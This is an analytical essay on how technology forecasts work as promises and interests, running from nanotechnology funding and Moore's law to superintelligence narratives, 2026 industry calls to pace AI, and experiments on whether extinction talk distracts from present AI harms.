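The federal nanotechnology program never made the assembler a goal. Keiper complained in 2003 that none of the federal money for nanotechnology was going to it, and the Foresight Institute writes that the large majority of the support was not for atomically precise manufacturing. In his open letter *Dear Mr. President*, Drexler asked for molecular machine systems to become a central priority. Congress passed a nanotechnology act in 2003, but the feasibility study it ordered was about "molecular self-assembly", a much less controversial subject. In 2005, with annual spending about to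 pass $1 billion, *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* in The New Atlantis noted a discrepancy between what Congress expected and what federal funds supported.

Drexler's supporters often say that chemists and materials scientists hijacked a program built on his vision. A reader commenting in The New Atlantis called this a futurists' fable and said the reality was more complex. Spending figures tend to support the reader. Federal spending on nanotechnology was already $116 million in 1997. It grew by about a third a year until 2000 and at about the same rate, at least 30 percent a year, from then until 2005. The initiative may have been necessary to sustain that growth as the sums got larger, but it did not suddenly enrich a neglected field.

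Some of the growth also came from relabelling existing research. Moriarty wrote in 2005 that much of what passed for nanotechnology was mature research with a "funding-friendly" new spin. Twenty years earlier, surface scientists had described many arrangements of atoms on crystals as surface reconstructions, but by 2005 they called them nanowires, nanorods or nanodots whenever they could. Relabelling raises a field's official budget even if nobody does anything new, so such budgets overstate what a promise has achieved.

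In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), Cynthia Selin studied this struggle over the word as a dispute about time. Drexler used "nanotechnology" for a future technology, which was appealing because of what it would one day do. Scientists, officials and companies applied the word to current work, where they had results to show and products to sell. But a definition based on size alone has little appeal, so they still needed the excitement of Drexler's vision. They kept the large promises while distancing themselves from Drexler, who had made many of them.

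The US government forecast a nanotechnology market of $1 trillion by 2015. A study partly funded by the National Science Foundation, which had helped to make the forecast, found in 2014 that sales had already passed that figure. The study counted the value of finished products that used nanotechnology, even when the nanotechnology was a small part of them. As with Moore's law, the forecast came true partly because the definition was flexible.

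Vague promises can also delay the technology they describe. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines drug delivery and flexible electronics, two fields that nanotechnology was supposed to help in many ways. The open-ended promise impressed governments, but companies hesitated to invest because nobody had established which product customers would want, and each waited for another to go first. Moore's law avoided this problem because suppliers could tell from it what to make and when.

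### Whether the theory predicts or measures anything

The promise-requirement cycle describes Moore's law, European television and membranes about equally well, although they turned out very differently, which makes it less useful for judging which promises to believe. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, accepts the framework but lists cases it does not explain. Investors abandon some technologies that have delivered results, while others keep attracting money after failing to deliver, as if the requirement could be put off forever. He thinks popularity explains part of the difference, but a promise's popularity is part of what the theory was meant to explain.

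Scholars who start from famous successes and failures will not learn how often an ordinary promise works. Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception" and argues that innovators are generally terrible at managing expectations. *Comparing technological hype cycles*, by Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, is somewhat more systematic, comparing hype in internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors. The three episodes had different shapes, which is a reason to distrust the single curve of hype and disappointment that the consulting firm Gartner sells.

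A few studies do measure effects, mostly outside this branch of sociology. In 2001 the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares beat the expected return by about 74 percentage points. Companies with hardly any internet business gained as much as the others. This is strong evidence that a label alone can attract money, at least during a bubble.

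In a 2024 study, Hao Peng and colleagues compared tens of thousands of funded and rejected grant applications to three large funders. Applications with more promotional words, such as "unique" or "groundbreaking", were up to twice as likely to succeed. But these applications also tended to be more innovative, and the resulting papers got more citations. The funders may therefore have been responding to better ideas as well as bolder language.

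Evidence about what happens after hype ends supports the theory less strongly. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard found in 2010 that press attention to stationary fuel cells, which generate power for buildings, had collapsed after the promised products failed to arrive. Research and development continued anyway. *Biomass boom or bubble?* suggests that expectations matter most early on, when a technology still performs badly, so that is the stage at which to look for larger effects.

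The best experiment on self-fulfilling beliefs comes from music. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let about 12,000 people listen to unknown songs on a website, see how often others had downloaded each one, and download the ones they liked. For some visitors, the researchers secretly reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then did about as well or as badly as their false ranking suggested, but the best ones gradually climbed back toward the top. Visitors who saw the false ranking also downloaded fewer songs overall. False beliefs about popularity partly came true, but the quality of the songs limited this effect, and physics limits technology much more strictly.

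### Belief as a cause and as evidence

Belief in a forecast can help to bring a technology about by attracting funding for the work, so showing that a forecast raised money does not refute it. A critic who proves that a prediction is hype has explained why people repeat it but has not shown that it is false. Much of the sociology of expectations is neutral on whether forecasts are true, though readers often take it as debunking them.

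The same reasoning weakens the forecasters' case. If an industry spent billions to stay on a curve, its success is poor evidence for Kurzweil's claim that the curve follows a law of evolution. His predictions have been most accurate in computing hardware, where companies had organized themselves to meet a forecast. A trend that depends on shared belief can also end when people stop believing in it.

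MacKenzie and Yuval Millo documented a price forecast whose use first made it more accurate and later less accurate. In 1973 economists published a formula for the value of stock options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. It fitted the market badly at first. Traders then began carrying printed sheets of the formula's values and betting against prices that differed from them, and the fit improved greatly. The formula also inspired a method of insuring portfolios by selling shares automatically as prices fell. In October 1987 such selling worsened a market crash, and option prices have departed from the formula ever since.

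A belief of this kind can change prices because a price is what people are willing to pay. In technology, it can supply money, talent and agreement on what to do next. For most of Moore's law, chipmakers mainly needed those things, and they had them. Molecular manufacturing is harder to judge because it had publicity but hardly any money. In 2008 the US nanotechnology program was spending about $1.5 billion a year, more than 2,000 times the yearly value of Moriarty's grant for work on diamond. More money would probably have produced experiments like CBN's sooner, but it could not have guaranteed that the reactions would work.

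Warnings are even harder to judge than promises, because if people heed a warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning looks mistaken. Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Joy feared, and his article may have helped to discourage funding for them. But a better explanation is that nobody knew the chemistry needed to build one in 2000, and nobody knows it now.

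## Superintelligence forecasts as stories that serve interests and direct attention

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Many of today's best-known forecasts about it come from the heads of companies trying to build it, whereas Joy was not selling the self-copying machines he warned about. Critics therefore ask what the forecasts do for the people who make them, and they often make three claims at once: the forecasts present a choice as inevitable, serve the forecasters, and draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

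Each of these three claims could be true without the others. Someone who gains nothing from a forecast can still convince people that its outcome is unavoidable, and a company can profit from a forecast that distracts nobody. Even if all three claims are true, superintelligence could still arrive on the predicted date.

### Plans, predictions and inevitability

Jones, who had argued about nanotechnology for more than a decade, compiled his e-book *Against Transhumanism* from earlier essays. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and many look forward to the singularity. Jones accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. He argues that technologies "don't develop themselves". People decide which ones to fund, and he thinks some past technologies might have developed in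 better directions under better political and economic conditions.

Jones also thinks the idea of the singularity draws on much older hopes. *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism* (Prisco, 2015) quotes an essay in which he traces them to two sources. The first is the British scientific left between the world wars. In 1929 the Marxist scientist Desmond Bernal imagined people improving themselves until they became masses of atoms in space, communicating by radiation. The second is the nineteenth-century Russian mystic Nikolai Fyodorov, who thought science would give people command of every atom and let them rebuild the bodies of the dead. Fyodorov influenced Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocketry.

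Giulio Prisco, a futurist and former president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, accepts this history and even calls transhumanism essentially a religious movement. But he considers the charge of determinism a straw man. He explains in his *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016) that when he and like-minded transhumanists say something "will" happen, they mean that they intend to do it.

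Prisco describes his own views accurately. He expects our grandchildren, or theirs, to achieve molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading (copying a person's mind to a computer), and he agrees with Jones that uploading will almost certainly come too late for anyone now alive. But Jones is right about Kurzweil, who gets his dates by extending a curve that he expects to continue regardless of what anyone plans.

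The forecasts' religious ancestry is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. Tsiolkovsky held a cosmic philosophy and still published a correct equation for the speed of a rocket in 1903. But people tend to check welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones, so when a forecast repeats an old hope, there is good reason to check its calculation more closely.

Other scholars have looked for determinism in what AI companies and their critics publish. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's, which has the same title as Becker's chapter, is about ten times longer. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text's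 wording and omissions support its author's authority.

He found the same four moves in both essays. Both writers deny being prophets and then prophesy. They present artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the next stage of human history. They admit real risks, but within a story that ends well, and they make companies like their own seem necessary to that ending without presenting them as businesses.

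Barkett calls the result a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared and institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through technology. Scholars first applied the term to governments. Barkett worries that companies can now fix such a picture in the public mind without being answerable to voters. Competitors have good reasons to sound different, and he thinks the two companies' similar positions help explain why the essays are still so alike.

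Two essays are too few to establish that. Both are letters to humanity from a chief executive, so the genre might explain their similarities just as well. Comparing them with similar essays by people who don't run AI companies would help test this. Kurzweil was already presenting the singularity as a stage of evolution in 2005, when he wasn't part of a race between AI laboratories. Barkett also acknowledges that his method cannot show whether readers believed anything in the essays.

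*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters to explain why excitement about it has lasted so long. Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints. "Deep hype," as the paper calls it, rests on promises to transform civilization at some vague future time, so nobody can check them now and investors can keep putting in money. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI means, when it will come and whether humanity will survive it. The paper is theoretical and illustrates its idea with examples without testing it.

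The term "deep hype" fits promises about an AGI that nobody has defined. It fits the classic forecasts less well, since Vinge and Kurzweil both gave dates that are now only a few years away. It also fits METR's time horizons less well, because anyone can check them every few months. Kurzweil's predictions about "all of technology" fit the term much better.

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three rival camps by analyzing one manifesto from each:

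- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, calls for faster development and treats regulation as an obstacle.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, emphasizes communities that present systems harm and their right to refuse them.

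They asked what future each text describes, whose values it favors, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much people can still change. They conclude that each camp treats the course of technology as predetermined and so narrows the policies that governments consider.

Their own reading of the texts does not support this claim very well. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development and to be able to switch it off, which would be pointless if nothing could be changed. By their account, DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. Andreessen's manifesto fits the claim best. Choosing one text for each camp also leaves out anyone who worries about both extinction and biased software.

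These discussions would be clearer if critics separated two meanings of "inevitable": that nobody can stop a technology, and that no company can stop it alone because its rivals would carry on. Company leaders often rely on the second claim, which could be true even if technological determinism is false. The appropriate response to it is an agreement among rivals, not resignation. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although any manufacturer that stopped making them alone would have lost sales to the others.

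### Who gains from the forecasts

Carrico (2015), in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, quotes Jones as writing that one could call transhumanism the state religion of Silicon Valley's free-market politics, and that like all state religions "its purpose is to justify the power of the incumbents". Jones was summarizing the views of Dale Carrico, a rhetoric scholar who thinks futurists make a living by telling rich people what they want to hear. Prisco answered that the rich exploit every trend, and that other people are trying to use the same technologies to take power back.

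The fullest recent version of this case is *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant guardians against it, a role that requires enormous investment and leaves decisions in their hands. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can also ask investors to overlook its lack of profits.

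O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it conflicted with the interests of capital. The episode shows that the board could not control the company. It is weaker evidence of whether the employees believed the forecasts, since people who expect AGI soon might think it especially important to keep a leader they trust.

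O'Sullivan also argues that AGI always seems to be five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract money but too far off for forecasters to be held accountable. This argument, like Quiggin's comparison with fusion power, fits many earlier forecasts but not Kurzweil's, because he has not changed his date. The leading laboratories, too, will soon have to meet their own forecasts or explain why they failed.

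The AI Now Institute, an American research organization that studies AI's effects on society, focuses on how talk of AGI affects markets. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a machine that could solve any problem would justify almost any expense or harm. As an example, it cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's energy use by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute also describes a military computing program in the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to get what it wanted.

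The institute's best point is that even sincere warnings make AI look all-powerful and so help to sell it. OpenAI is a good example. Its founders wrote in 2015 that human-level AI could do society immense good or immense damage, and then set out to build it. The chain from promise to funding to new requirements can evidently also start with a threat.

But neither a motive for making a claim nor the hype around it makes the claim false. A roofer who says the roof leaks wants the work, but the roof may still leak. The motive affects how much to trust the roofer's word.

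Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that human-level AI will arrive within five years. If a company head would predict this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, the prediction should raise the listener's estimate only to 53 percent. If an independent forecaster would predict it 70 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, the prediction should raise the estimate to 78 percent. A strong motive can therefore make a forecast almost worthless as testimony. But the motive is no reason to lower the estimate below 50 percent, and it does not weaken evidence from measurements that other people can repeat.

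Many forecasters also had little to gain. Good and Vinge had no AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, said in 2023 that he was leaving Google mainly so that he could speak freely about its technology. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that the heads of AI companies signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside academics, politicians and others who don't share their interests. Such people can still gain fame, book sales or grants, but these rewards do not depend on building AI faster. O'Sullivan notes that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have funded much of the work on AI risk.

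Skeptics can have interests too. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg as one of those who doubted speculative predictions and wanted to focus on AI's current problems. At the time he was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which had good commercial reasons to avoid restrictions on its most advanced models.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, critics who explained superintelligence forecasts by the interests they serve had to account for company leaders who wanted to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*.

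In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. At the end of the month, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

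These calls fit poorly with O'Sullivan's earlier claim that the logic of competition ruled out any genuine pause, and with the idea that company leaders always present their technology as unstoppable. But Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies gaining control of rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors.

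This is a reasonable suspicion about some parts of the plan. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company that spends billions every quarter on computing would hardly notice, while a start-up might have to close. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would delay the leading companies and let others catch up, but one that applied to every company after each new model would help preserve the leaders' advantage.

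O'Sullivan thinks company leaders talk about danger to avoid regulation, and Sacks thinks they do it to obtain regulation. Between them, almost anything a company head says about danger counts as self-interest. A more useful test is whether the speaker supports a rule that would cost his own company more than its rivals, and whether he still supports it when lawmakers are ready to pass it. Some earlier rules already count against the idea that talk of extreme risk merely protects companies. O'Sullivan cites a 2023 executive order by President Biden as an example of misplaced attention, but its strictest duties fell on the developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

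### How "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes the misplaced attention that results from a pattern he found in writing on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. A sentence begins with something that might be possible one day and ends with a consequence that demands action now. The writer has dropped the "if" along the way, so readers debate a future that nobody has shown to be likely.

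One of his examples is molecular manufacturing. The argument is that if it becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, people must prepare now for worldwide abundance and a new kind of economy. Another is life extension. If people could ever abolish aging, withholding the treatment might amount to killing. Enthusiasts shorten this argument until anyone who doubts the research today seems an accomplice to murder.

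Nordmann objects to only some statements about the future. He contrasts these examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That warning leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, which are both questions about present conditions. In the cases he criticizes, people skip those questions and start planning for the result.

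Nordmann gives three reasons for resisting the pattern. The first is that it depends on credulity. He quotes a Guardian article about brain implants and memory enhancement whose writer asked "Sound far-fetched?" and answered that it was anything but. The writer cited the debate these predictions had provoked but consulted no brain scientists. The second reason is that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", and people who spend it on incredible futures have less for present developments. In *Against nanoethics*, a post on Soft Machines, Jones describes this as an argument about opportunity cost. Nordmann's third reason is that the questions are unintelligible. Vinge's version of the singularity is especially open to this objection, because people can't work out the ethics of a world they can't foresee.

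Nordmann preferred that ethicists examine whether scientists' promises are honest and who gets the research money, or else wait for a definite problem. He thought one such problem, the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, had led to a useful debate about risk.

A year later, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that a ban on speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She called the issue of speculation "a red herring". She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

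The calculation is simple. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that preparation would remove and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

Spending $10 million on research that would remove a tenth of the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above one in 10,000. An unlikely disaster can therefore deserve attention, and people insure their houses against fire on similar reasoning.

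However, insurers know how often houses burn down. Nobody in 2007 could have said whether the chance of runaway nanomachines was one in 1,000 or one in a billion, and with the figures above, the formula leads to opposite decisions in those two cases. People can also imagine any number of disasters. To use Roache's argument, they must first ask how likely the outcome is, which is the question Nordmann says they skip, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Roache is right that a low probability does not settle the matter, but somebody still has to estimate that probability, as Nordmann rightly argues.

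Other philosophers have tried to define a proper role for speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can draw attention to neglected values, offer a new view of an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Grunwald, a German scholar who studies how to assess new technologies, agrees that speculation has a place, but as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. He thinks anyone doing it should first make clear how much is known about the future in question. People were discussing the ethics of nanofactories before anyone had mechanically moved a single hydrogen atom, and making this clear would have prevented much confusion among readers.

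Nordmann's criticism applies to superintelligence less strongly now than it did in 2007. One of his examples was the suggestion to rewrite criminal law to hold machines responsible if they become more independent. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, so lawyers have actual cases to consider. His criticism still fits scenarios with several remote steps, such as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, where somebody would have to assess each "if" before the final "then" justified much funding.

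### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on extreme risks, disputes this demand. The editors' concern was much like Nordmann's, but about biased software and misinformation rather than nanoparticles. Jones similarly feared that interest in mind uploading could help computational neuroscience win money that experimental work on diseases such as Alzheimer's needed more. Prisco replied that citizens who try to influence research budgets are taking part in democracy, and that a few scouts do not cost much.

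Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument down into premises. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases investment in AI, lets company heads dominate the policy debate, turns public discussion toward the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it increases investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the growing fear. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but their objection about cause and effect is sound regardless of that affiliation.

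The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

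In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

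Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives p-values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi ran many tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

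| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
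| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the changes are increases, so in these experiments fear of one danger generally did not replace fear of another. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which was very close to the usual significance threshold (0.05). The third experiment did not reproduce this drop, and its result deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its unadjusted p-value implies that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

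Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The word "automatically" is a careful choice, since the experiments measured survey answers after five headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. The participants lived in two rich countries and were recruited through a paid survey website.

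Participants also didn't have to choose between outcomes when rating them. A person can give both extinction and biased hiring software nine points out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

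There is much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, cites the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators unresolved. O'Sullivan points to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, whose work centers on extreme risks. He concedes that the European Union's AI Act also tries to regulate present harms.

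None of these examples shows what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To show that the forecasts distracted governments, researchers would need evidence that governments would otherwise have acted sooner on other problems, such as software that monitors warehouse workers. They could look for it in the time legislators spend on each subject, regulators' budgets, and university grants. Warnings about extinction could also have drawn politicians' attention to AI and led them to deal with its other problems.

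Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend that campaigners for stricter rules talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, stories about extinction don't hold the public's attention for long, so they probably don't explain why the public neglects other harms. Such stories could still persuade the much smaller audience of officials and donors.
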